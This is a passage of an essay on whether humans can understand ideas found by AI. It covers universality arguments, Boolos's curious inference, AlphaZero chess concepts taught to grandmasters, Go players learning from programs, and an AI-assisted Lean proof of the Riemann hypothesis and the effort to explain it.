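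In another online debate, someone asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 is a universal learner, and then asked about 80 and 90. They challenged believers in universality to name the score at which it begins. Believers would also have to explain why someone scoring ten points lower could not learn everything, when scoring ten points higher would only make learning faster.

Computing offers an example of how such a threshold could exist. Suppose a machine has two rules for combining digits. One gives 1 only if both digits are 1, and the other gives 1 only if at least one of them is. Given only 0s, the machine can never produce a 1. With a third rule that swaps 0 and 1, it can compute any logical function of its inputs. Further rules would save steps but wouldn't let it compute any new functions. So one small addition can make a system universal, but nobody has identified a corresponding addition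 that would give a mind a universal ability to explain.

Defenders of universality also replied that a broken laptop does not show that computers in general aren't universal. This is a good answer if the claim is about human minds in general, but it does not support Deutsch's stronger claim that nearly every adult could understand quantum computing.

### Memory, time and what might lie above us

A universal computer would need unlimited memory, which no brain has. One contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that limited memory restricts which theories a person can consider, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in kind. Another replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. Paper and computers provide more storage, but a person may still be unable to combine everything they have stored.

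Deutsch told Patel that he doesn't literally mean people can do any computation, because they die and some computations would take longer than the age of the universe. His example was the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list. Checking every route around 30 cities, at a billion routes a second, would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe. But programs can find the shortest route quickly with methods that rule out huge numbers of routes at once, so whether a problem can be solved in practice can depend more on the method than on the computer's speed.

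Another contributor imagines gradually adding better hardware to a person's brain. That person might come to understand anything, but might not be able to explain it to their former self. Deutsch counts such additions among the ways technology can equalise speed and memory. Unlike paper, though, they change the mind itself. If people could grasp an idea only after such changes, the human mind as it is now still could not grasp it.

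In a related debate, one writer argued that nothing can be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, because a mind that can learn anything has no higher level to reach. Chimpanzees could never build aircraft and rockets as humans have, but the writer could think of nothing useful that a superintelligence could do and human civilisation never could, even over the lifetime of the universe. The writer thought a superintelligence would only do things faster or more efficiently. Vinding reached a similar conclusion from the role of language and culture.

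A critic asked whether a chimpanzee could have made the same argument after looking at an ant. Chimpanzees have no language to make it in, which is part of the difference the writer had in mind. But the critic has a point, since humans may be as unable as chimpanzees to imagine the abilities they lack.

Another critic compared languages with ways of writing numbers. Ordinary digits are universal in the sense that they can express any whole number. But whole numbers leave out fractions, and fractions leave out the square root of 2. A system can therefore be complete for one purpose and still leave out things its users have not thought of. People later added fractions, irrational numbers and complex numbers, which suggests that they can extend an incomplete system but doesn't show whether they could make every possible extension.

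### Wolpert's ant

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, David Wolpert (2022) argues that human thought is probably very limited. Brains use a lot of energy, so he expects evolution to have given our ancestors only the minds they needed to survive on the African savanna. Writing, culture and technology have since greatly extended what those minds can do, but Wolpert doubts they have given us any wholly new kind of ability.

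Early humans had to copy complicated skills such as making fire, and Deutsch argues that they couldn't do this without understanding what each action was for. So a general ability to explain things could have evolved because it helped people preserve what they already knew, even though they hardly ever used it to invent anything.

Wolpert also makes an "admittedly crude" statistical argument: none of the billions of other species that have ever lived could fully understand reality, so humans probably can't either. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after *n* failures in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial will also fail is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After a billion failures, that leaves about one chance in a billion of success. But the rule is no use when the next case differs from the others in a way that matters. No other species can learn calculus, so the same reasoning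 would give humans about one chance in a billion of learning it.

One of Wolpert's arguments is about the form of mathematics. Every statement in human mathematics, such as "1 + 1 = 2", is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, and a proof is a finite series of such statements. Human language has the same form, and Wolpert finds it suspicious that the form we use for conversation should also be exactly what we need to describe reality. If we could describe the world only in this form, we might think it was enough even if it wasn't.

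A finite string can describe something infinite, though. The phrase "the square root of 2" identifies a number whose decimal digits never end, and people can prove a great deal about it. Wolpert accepts that mathematicians can reason about infinite proofs and sentences, but he thinks finite descriptions only refer to these infinite things, which our minds can't grasp directly.

It is also hard to see how this limit would let an AI think things that we can't. Ordinary computers and the programs that run on them also work with finite strings of symbols, so any part of mathematics that finite strings can't capture is out of their reach too. Wolpert considers computers more powerful than Turing machines, but nobody has built one.

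The same applies to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some arithmetical statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding one of these statements as a new axiom produces a stronger system, but that system leaves others. An AI that used such a system would face the same limit. Wolpert is asking about things that we can't even conceive of. He says that Gödel's theorem is not his main concern, because people can describe what it rules out.

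His example is a paramecium, a single-celled organism that can't form the idea of a question. Humans may likewise be unable to form other ideas that are just as basic and are necessary for understanding reality. McGinn raised a similar possibility about questions we can't ask, and it is just as hard to test. Wolpert admits that an essay written in English sentences is subject to the limits it describes, and that asking questions may itself be the wrong approach. He expects humans to be succeeded by biological or artificial minds that can conceive of more than we can, and suggests that we ask them.

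### A proof too long to write down

In *A Curious Inference* (1987), the logician George Boolos gave an example in which one concept makes possible what no amount of computing could. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) sets out the example's five premises and conclusion. In them, s means "the number after", so s1 is 2 and ssss1 is 5.

| | Statement | Meaning for whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
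| Premise 1 | f(n, 1) = s1 | f(n, 1) is always 2 |
| Premise 2 | f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x) | When x goes up by 1, f(1, x) goes up by 2 |
| Premise 3 | f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)) | Each new value comes from applying the row above to the previous value |
| Premise 4 | D(1) | 1 has the property D |
| Premise 5 | If D(x), then D(sx) | If a number has D, so does the next number |
| Conclusion | D(f(ssss1, ssss1)) | f(5, 5) has D |

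The values of f grow extremely fast. For example, f(2, 3) is f(1, f(2, 2)), which is f(1, 4), or 8.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a stack of 65,536 twos |

In a stack of twos, each 2 is the exponent of the one below. A stack of three is 2 to the power of 2², or 16, and a stack of four is 65,536. A stack of five is a number with 19,729 digits. The number f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

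The conclusion seems obvious. The number 1 has D, and whenever a number has D, the next one does too, so every whole number must have D, including f(5, 5). This reasoning uses the principle of induction, which says that a property holds for every whole number if it holds for 1 and always carries over from one number to the next. With this principle, the proof would take two steps, but Benzmüller and Kerber point out in *A Lost Proof* that the premises don't include it.

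First-order logic, the standard system for formal proofs, has rules for reasoning about all things but not about all properties of things. With only Boolos's premises, a first-order proof in effect has to show that D holds for 1, then 2, then 3, and so on up to f(5, 5). Boolos estimated that any such proof in a standard system would have at least f(4, 4) symbols. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, so no person or computer could ever write the proof down.

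Second-order logic also allows reasoning about all properties, which makes a short, five-step proof possible. A property is inductive if 1 has it and the next thing after anything that has it also has it. N is the collection of things that have every inductive property.

1. D is inductive, by premises 4 and 5, so everything in N has D.
2. 1 is in N, and if something is in N, so is the next thing. So 2, 3, 4 and 5 are in N.
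3. If x is in N, then f(1, x) is in N. This holds when x is 1, because f(1, 1) is 2. Whenever it holds for x it also holds for the next number, because the value only moves two places further on. So it is an inductive property of x, and everything in N has it.
4. Suppose that row n of the table never leads out of N, meaning that f(n, x) is in N whenever x is. Then the next row never does either. It starts at 2, and each later value comes from applying row n to a value already in N.
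5. So "row n never leads out of N" is an inductive property of n. Since 5 is in N, the fifth row has this property, and f(5, 5) is in N. By step 1, f(5, 5) has D.

According to Ketland, the full second-order proof is less than a page long. Ketland later divided it into fourteen short results and had a computer check them (*Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, 2022).

The same is true of more ordinary inferences. If 100 people in a room each live in one of the 99 houses on a street, at least two of them must share a house. Most people see this at once, but Ketland estimates that a first-order proof with no mention of numbers or sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols. Boolos concluded that first-order logic can't be a good model of how people recognise that such inferences are valid.

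Boolos's example counts against the idea that technology can make up for any difference between two minds. A mind that could reason only in first-order logic from those five premises could use every computer in the world and still never reach the conclusion, while a mind with the concept N needs less than a page. An AI might have a concept that gives it a similar advantage over us. Gödel observed in 1936 that there is a series of ever stronger logics, and that each step up drastically shortens infinitely many proofs.

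But it also supports Deutsch, because humans found N. The mathematicians Gottlob Frege and Richard Dedekind defined the whole numbers in essentially this way in the nineteenth century. The definition is one sentence long, and a reader new to it can learn it in a few minutes. In *The Theory of Everything*, a chapter of an earlier book, Deutsch writes that understanding depends on having the right concepts, explanations and theories, not on knowing a lot of facts. For example, many astrophysicists fully understand how the planets move, though none could memorise all the observations.

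Finding such a concept is much harder than using it. Benzmüller and Kerber thought that someone who did not know about induction would have almost no chance of inventing the trick. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave Boolos's problem to several theorem-proving programs. The programs could not solve it alone. After people supplied two definitions, one of inductive properties and one based on N, the programs found the intermediate results and a short proof without further help. These were specialised programs, and AI models have since proved much harder theorems.

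An AI could give people such a definition if it was short enough to teach and built from ideas they already had. N meets both conditions, but an AI's most useful concepts might not.

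## Chess grandmasters taught by AlphaZero

Boolos's example showed that a concept can be very hard to find but easy to learn. If an AI's best ideas are like that, people should be able to learn them from well-chosen examples. Chess is a convenient test because programs have played better than any human since around the late 1990s, and a player who learns a new idea should find better moves.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to teach four of the world's best chess players ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. The final version of the study appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

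### Finding an idea inside the program

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers. In one of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied, the list has 16,384 numbers. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, given by a weight for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. For example, if a position were represented by only three numbers, (2, 5, 1), a direction with weights (1, 0, 3) would give it a score of 2 + 0 + 3 = 5.

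Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and picks the one it rates best. Schut and colleagues found these directions by comparing the chosen line of play with a weaker one that AlphaZero rejected, and looking for a direction that gave the chosen line the higher score at each move. If the better line leads to (4, 5, 1) and the weaker one to (2, 5, 1), only the first number differs, so the direction needs a positive weight on that number. Real positions differ in thousands of numbers, so many directions would fit. The researchers therefore added more weaker lines that branched off later, and took the direction with the smallest total weight, which leaves most weights at zero. They also allowed for concepts that the better line avoids, such as losing a piece.

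The researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one, so it had presumably learned something late in training that mattered in those positions.

This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered in two ways. They first checked whether an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples. They chose a copy that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept, then trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training by playing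 itself.

Next, the researchers removed concepts that already appeared in human games. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns could reconstruct it more accurately than the same number of human patterns. This eliminated 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. But this test measures what grandmasters have played, and they may have avoided a good idea only because their teachers told them it was bad.

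### A bishop that stops on the way

In one test position, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead, and Black pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to chase it away. The bishop then retreats to e3. The position is the same as if the bishop had gone straight there, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

That small difference matters because White soon gives up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White then keeps bringing out other pieces, with no immediate gain from the sacrifice. White stands better because Black's king is vulnerable with the pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

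The method identified a second position as an example of the same concept. White makes a quiet queen move and can later advance one of the pawns in front of its own king. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained that the queen move stops a black knight from advancing and protects a pawn, but called the later pawn push "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four new ones afterwards.

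Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. They describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of White's pieces, but warn that this description may be incomplete. So the grandmaster could explain why particular moves worked and could find some new ones, but nobody could state the general idea exactly.

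### Scores before and after

All four players had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. For each concept, they first tried four puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried four new puzzles. The researchers gave them no explanations in words and never told them which puzzles belonged together. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

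| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters got 13 of 52 puzzles right before studying and 24 of 51 afterward. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain is statistically significant. A cruder check is less decisive. If studying made no difference and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be up or down, at least eight would be improvements about 5% of the time.

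The players may also have improved for reasons other than learning the concepts. After a dozen puzzles with strange answers, a grandmaster might start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think such experienced players are less likely to be affected because they already look for unusual ideas. With the network pupil, the researchers also tested training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They didn't have a second group of grandmasters study such positions for the same length of time, so we can't tell how much of the players' gain came from the concepts.

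### Ideas that no grandmaster saw

The step that checked whether concepts were teachable removed 97.6% of the candidates. The paper attributes this figure to the rule for choosing a pupil, which had to be a late copy of AlphaZero that still disagreed with the final version on most of a concept's positions. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 97.6% of AlphaZero's ideas are unteachable.

If AlphaZero had an idea that no learner could pick up from examples, the selection step would have removed it before any grandmaster saw it. The method would also have missed any idea that does not correspond to a single direction in the network. Success on eight of the 13 concepts is therefore evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman program's ideas, but it shows very little about what share they could learn.

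The network pupil was also a poor stand-in for a person. It had the same design as its teacher, so it might easily learn something that would baffle a human. It might also fail to learn an idea that a human could learn from a good explanation. A better experiment would include some of the concepts that the pupil failed to learn.

The five concepts on which the players did not improve are weak evidence of a limit on what humans can understand. Each player had only four new puzzles per concept and a fixed amount of time, and could not try a move to see how AlphaZero would reply. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this kind of interaction.

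AlphaZero's ideas may also have been easier to teach because they overlap with human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be detected in its network, although it had never seen a human game. The bishop manoeuvre combines two ideas every grandmaster knows, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people partly in when it uses such ideas and how it combines them, and that it gives less weight to the point values of pieces.

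Some networks match human concepts less closely. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. These results don't show whether a person could learn what the deeper layers represent.

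### Whether Go players learned reasons or moves

More than a thousand professional players of the board game Go have been learning from superhuman programs since 2016, when AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Their quality hardly changed until 2016 and then rose.

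Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) found a similar improvement across 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals, measuring each move by how much it changed the player's chance of winning. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, the average move improved by more than half a percentage point in the year after a strong free program came out in early 2017, and by about two points in less than two years. The review also describes a natural experiment in South Korea, where Go players in the army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement.

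It does not show whether the players worked out why the program's moves were good or just memorised them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched AI moves much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy the AI's solutions and pass them on. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, now plays the same move as the AI more than 37% of the time.

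*AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*, a 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Go players train to reproduce the program's moves even when they don't understand its thinking. In a passage towforce (2026) posted on a chess forum in *Article*, one top player says the AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". Lee Sedol compares this kind of training to copying from an answer key.

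Shin and colleagues found that professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had played before, and that these moves were associated with better decisions. Their novelty doesn't rule out copying, because a player could have found such a move on a computer the night before. A stricter test would use positions that neither player could have prepared. Players who had learned the reasons behind the moves would do better there than before 2016, but players who had only memorised moves would not.

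Shin Jin-seo faced positions of that sort in a 2026 match. He played three games against KataGo, a leading Go program, with a two-stone handicap that Lantz, in *go lives*, compares to about one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the other two. Nobody can memorise an answer to everything KataGo might play, so the wins required a good deal of judgement. But he might have had that judgement without studying AI.

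Without a handicap, the best human go players remain far behind the strongest programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the best human Elo ratings below 3,900 and AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, at 5,185. A player 1,285 points behind should win about one game in 1,600. Part of this gap could come from ideas that people have not learned, and part from the number of continuations a program can check before each move. A player could understand every idea the program uses and still lose because they can't calculate as far ahead. That would be a practical limit, and we can't tell from these ratings how much of the gap it explains.

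### Teaching with words

The grandmasters had to work out AlphaZero's ideas from examples alone, which may be an unnecessarily hard way to learn. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues in which people could not reliably work out a concept from examples, but could apply it to new cases when given a definition that a machine had learned.

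Language models could in principle supply such definitions and answer questions about them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach people its own concepts through conversation. To teach a superhuman chess concept, the model might give examples and quiz the learner to find out what they had missed. The learner would then have to say whether new positions showed the concept.

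*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations written by language models on 144 people. The participants had to find the one faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to split the possible faults in half with each test. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four always leaves four, while a one-and-seven split usually leaves seven. Participants then tried similar problems about blocked water pipes and about finding a number in an ordered list.

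One group practised without explanations, another with explanations written by language models, and a third with short ones written by human experts. Overall, the three groups did about equally well. Among the 56 people who had done best on the first problem, those given the experts' explanations beat those given none by about one standard deviation on the circuits, but the language models' explanations made no difference. Ai and colleagues found this advantage in an exploratory analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

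Three language models, two of which had helped write the explanations, had rated the unhelpful ones highly. Ai and colleagues think these explanations were too long and complicated for such a simple task. The models they used, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now far out of date, and newer ones may explain better. Most adults can learn the idea of halving the possibilities, so when people fail to learn something from an AI, the explanation may be at fault rather than the human mind.

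*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* suggests a harder test, in which an AI teaches scientists a discovery and they must then solve problems they could not solve before. For example, a mathematician who had learned from an AI's proof might use its method to prove a different theorem.

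## The machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Computers have checked every step, and the proof is correct. But when it came out, nobody, including Alpöge, could fully explain why it works.

### Primes, waves and zeros

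The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, the fraction of numbers that are prime is roughly 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these fractions gives an estimate of how many primes are below x. Below one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130. If the hypothesis is true, then for any x above about 2,657 the error is less than √x × ln x ÷ 8π, which is about 550 when x is one million.

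Riemann found that the error is made up of waves. Each wave comes from a zero of the zeta function, a complex number where the function equals 0. If the zero has real part b, its wave's height grows roughly like x to the power b. According to the hypothesis, every zero that produces a wave has real part ½, so no wave grows faster than about √x. At x = 10²⁰, √x is 10¹⁰. A zero with real part 0.6 would produce a wave about 10¹² high, a hundred times higher.

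### A proof without a paper

Alpöge (2026) writes in the announcement that he had planned since his student days to work on this problem eventually. His timeline of the work with Claude begins on 6 October. He steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that part of the mathematics the proof relies on was outside his expertise, and says that some of his descriptions of the proof paraphrase Claude's summaries and might make no sense.

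Alpöge published the proof only in Lean, a proof-checking language. In a footnote he mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he thought too unreadable to post. The first theorem in that version began with the fact that a number other than ½ must be greater or less than ½. Three days later he called the page count a joke. Landymore reports that the real figure was 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge had made the text as long as he could because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. "I bet most is unnecessary," Alpöge added.

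The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things:

1. The library's statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independently written checking programs accept the proof, so it doesn't depend on a bug in Lean.

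Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run many of the same checks on the day of the release. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one program checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published the four criteria eight days before the proof appeared. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his comment on the result: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

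### Twelve years of reading

The original proof has about 17 million lines. Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it, and on 25 November they released a far shorter version that proves the same five theorems. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the shorter version comes in a compact edition and a readable one. The table shows how long each would take to read at five seconds a line, 40 hours a week and 2,000 hours a year.

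| Version | Lines | Hours | Full-time reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,000,000 | 23,600 | 12 years |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 300,000 | 417 | 10 weeks |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 76,000 | 106 | under 3 weeks |

Within five days, the time needed to read the proof fell from a quarter of a career to a summer. But five seconds is enough to read a line and often not enough to follow it. At five minutes a line, the compact edition would take more than 6,300 hours, or about three years. It is also harder to read than the longer edition.

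The shortening shows that most of the original length was unnecessary. It doesn't show that anyone understands the proof, since Claude helped to shorten it and a computer confirmed that the shorter version was still correct. Rubinstein's computer check of the compact edition passed on 26 November.

### Long proofs of things people understand

A formal proof can be enormous even when people understand the theorem well. Specialists had understood Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's last theorem for decades when Claude translated it into 13 million lines of Lean in September 2026 (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). That is about 100,000 lines per page. At the same rate, the Riemann proof's 17 million lines would correspond to about 170 pages, though the comparison is rough because nobody translated that proof from a paper.

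Another project used Lean to confirm that the hypothesis holds for all zeros up to a height of 10⁸, which nobody doubted. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the project's count of 240 million lines, or 66 million without blank lines and documentation. That is many times longer than the proof of the whole hypothesis, which covers infinitely many zeros. A proof that checks one range after another can grow indefinitely without containing any difficult ideas.

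The first proof of a theorem is often much longer than it needs to be. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini almost proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations containing x⁵. His attempt was 500 pages long, and most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel published a six-page proof.

A proof's length can still limit what people can follow in practice, but it isn't evidence that any single idea in the proof is beyond human understanding. A short proof could be harder to follow than a long one if it relied on a concept that people couldn't form. George Boolos's example showed how much a single concept can shorten a proof, and Alpöge seems to expect the same here. McBurnett quotes him as saying that real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment".

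### How much people can explain so far

Bartosz Naskręcki published a map of the argument, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides it into 14 components and three main steps. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. Certain sums over the primes stay below a ceiling only slightly higher than √x. The ceiling holds throughout long stretches, such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are such stretches as far out as you like.
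2. A zero with a real part greater than ½ would produce a wave that breaks through the ceiling, so there is no such zero.
3. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other around ½. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which the second step rules out. So every zero has a real part of exactly ½.

Number theorists understand the second and third steps well. They have more trouble with the first, so the main thing they can't yet explain is why the ceiling holds.

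One idea behind the proof, as Alpöge describes it, descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov. That argument proves a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov builds a polynomial that has each solution as a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a root five times over, there are at most 20 solutions.

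The method uses calculus to produce repeated roots. For example, 3 is a double root of (x − 3)² because both this expression and its rate of change, 2(x − 3), are zero at x = 3. Whole numbers have no useful rate of change, which made it hard to apply the method to ordinary primes. Claude proposed imitating the repeated roots with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to N, the chain has about √N links, or about a thousand when N is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

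That outline takes a few minutes to read and gives a reason to look for a chain, but it doesn't explain why the chain produces the ceiling. That part uses a great deal of other mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

Several people soon began writing explanations. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a 164-page guide, written with Claude and two other AI systems, the day after the release and a 265-page version a day later. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it fully proves. But it works through the simplest case in full, which gives readers a place to start, as the first few numbers do for children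 learning to count.

Rubinstein later added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account, drafted by Claude, that lists every step it assumes without proof. By 1 December the mathematician Jack Thorne was ready to lecture on the proof in Cambridge, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding in to hear the lecture.

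Within ten days, a company called Axiom had also extended the method to a more general form of the hypothesis, though the extension so far assumes that three published theorems are correct. Using a result elsewhere is part of understanding it. But much of the work since November has relied on AI, and an AI system may be able to extend a method that the people directing it could not explain.

A readable AI-written guide to the Riemann proof could also be convincing and yet differ from the argument that the computers checked. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the written proof published with it. To rule out a mismatch, someone has to compare the guide with the code step by step, so Naskręcki's map links each of its steps to the relevant lines.

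### A refutation simplified within days

A month earlier, people had simplified another machine proof, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with three parts each, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". There are about a million choices to try for 20 letters and about 10³⁰ for 100. Under the hypothesis, no method can avoid exponential growth of this kind. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found a method that avoids it in October 2026. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

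So human experts can fail for years to find a result and still follow it fairly easily once a machine has found it. The Riemann proof may not be as easy to follow. A method for solving 3-SAT can be tried on small examples and doesn't depend on half a century of number theory. Torres notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years, although Alpöge's intuition was that the proof would be "massively simplified, likely immediately".

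### What a proof is for

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) think that mathematicians should not be satisfied with what machines have given them so far. They wrote *After Math* about the Navier–Stokes result, two months before the Riemann proof, and in it they distinguish two notions of proof. A machine can check a logical proof without understanding it. An intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, share and build on. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas that make the theorem true. Now an AI can produce a logical proof that is not intelligible, which they count as an answer but not a solution.

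They add that the opposite failure, an insightful argument that doesn't establish its conclusion, is at least as serious. One example is Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which appeared on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. Masullo wrote it without AI, in ordinary mathematical prose that people could read, whereas the machine proof was correct but nobody could read it. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated Masullo's argument into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument proves nothing because it rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

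In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof normally lets people check a result for themselves instead of taking someone's word for it. A mathematician who relies on the Lean certificate knows the hypothesis is true much as a patient knows a diagnosis from a doctor.

But calling an unexplained answer "empty" understates its value. As Yates points out, mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and all their conclusions are now proved. Many of those results came with explanations of their own. And De Toffoli and Duede's objection is about what the proof offers people now. They would presumably accept it as a genuine proof if someone explained it next year, so their argument gives no reason to think that nobody will.

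### Digesting proofs instead of producing them

Terence Tao proposes changing what mathematicians spend their time on. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from 20 November by how well people have "digested" them. The first, on the Euler equations for fluid flow, had a human-readable proof. The second, on the Navier–Stokes equations, had a paper that still needed work but followed a strategy experts recognised. The Riemann proof was the least digested. AI also did much of the work on the first two results, so AI-assisted proofs are not always hard to read.

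In the lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), which McBurnett quotes, Tao describes a shift from scarce proofs to abundant ones. He wants mathematicians to care less about who proves something first and more about explaining, refereeing and publishing it. He considers the last stage, which he calls canonicalization, the most valuable. This is when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarises his view that machines are already strong at generating proofs and are quickly getting better at verifying them, but that the later stages still need people.

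Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because AI tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. The 60,000-page version, which starts by explaining that numbers are either bigger or smaller than ½, is an extreme case. If poor exposition is the main obstacle, people lack a good explanation, which human experts or better models could provide.

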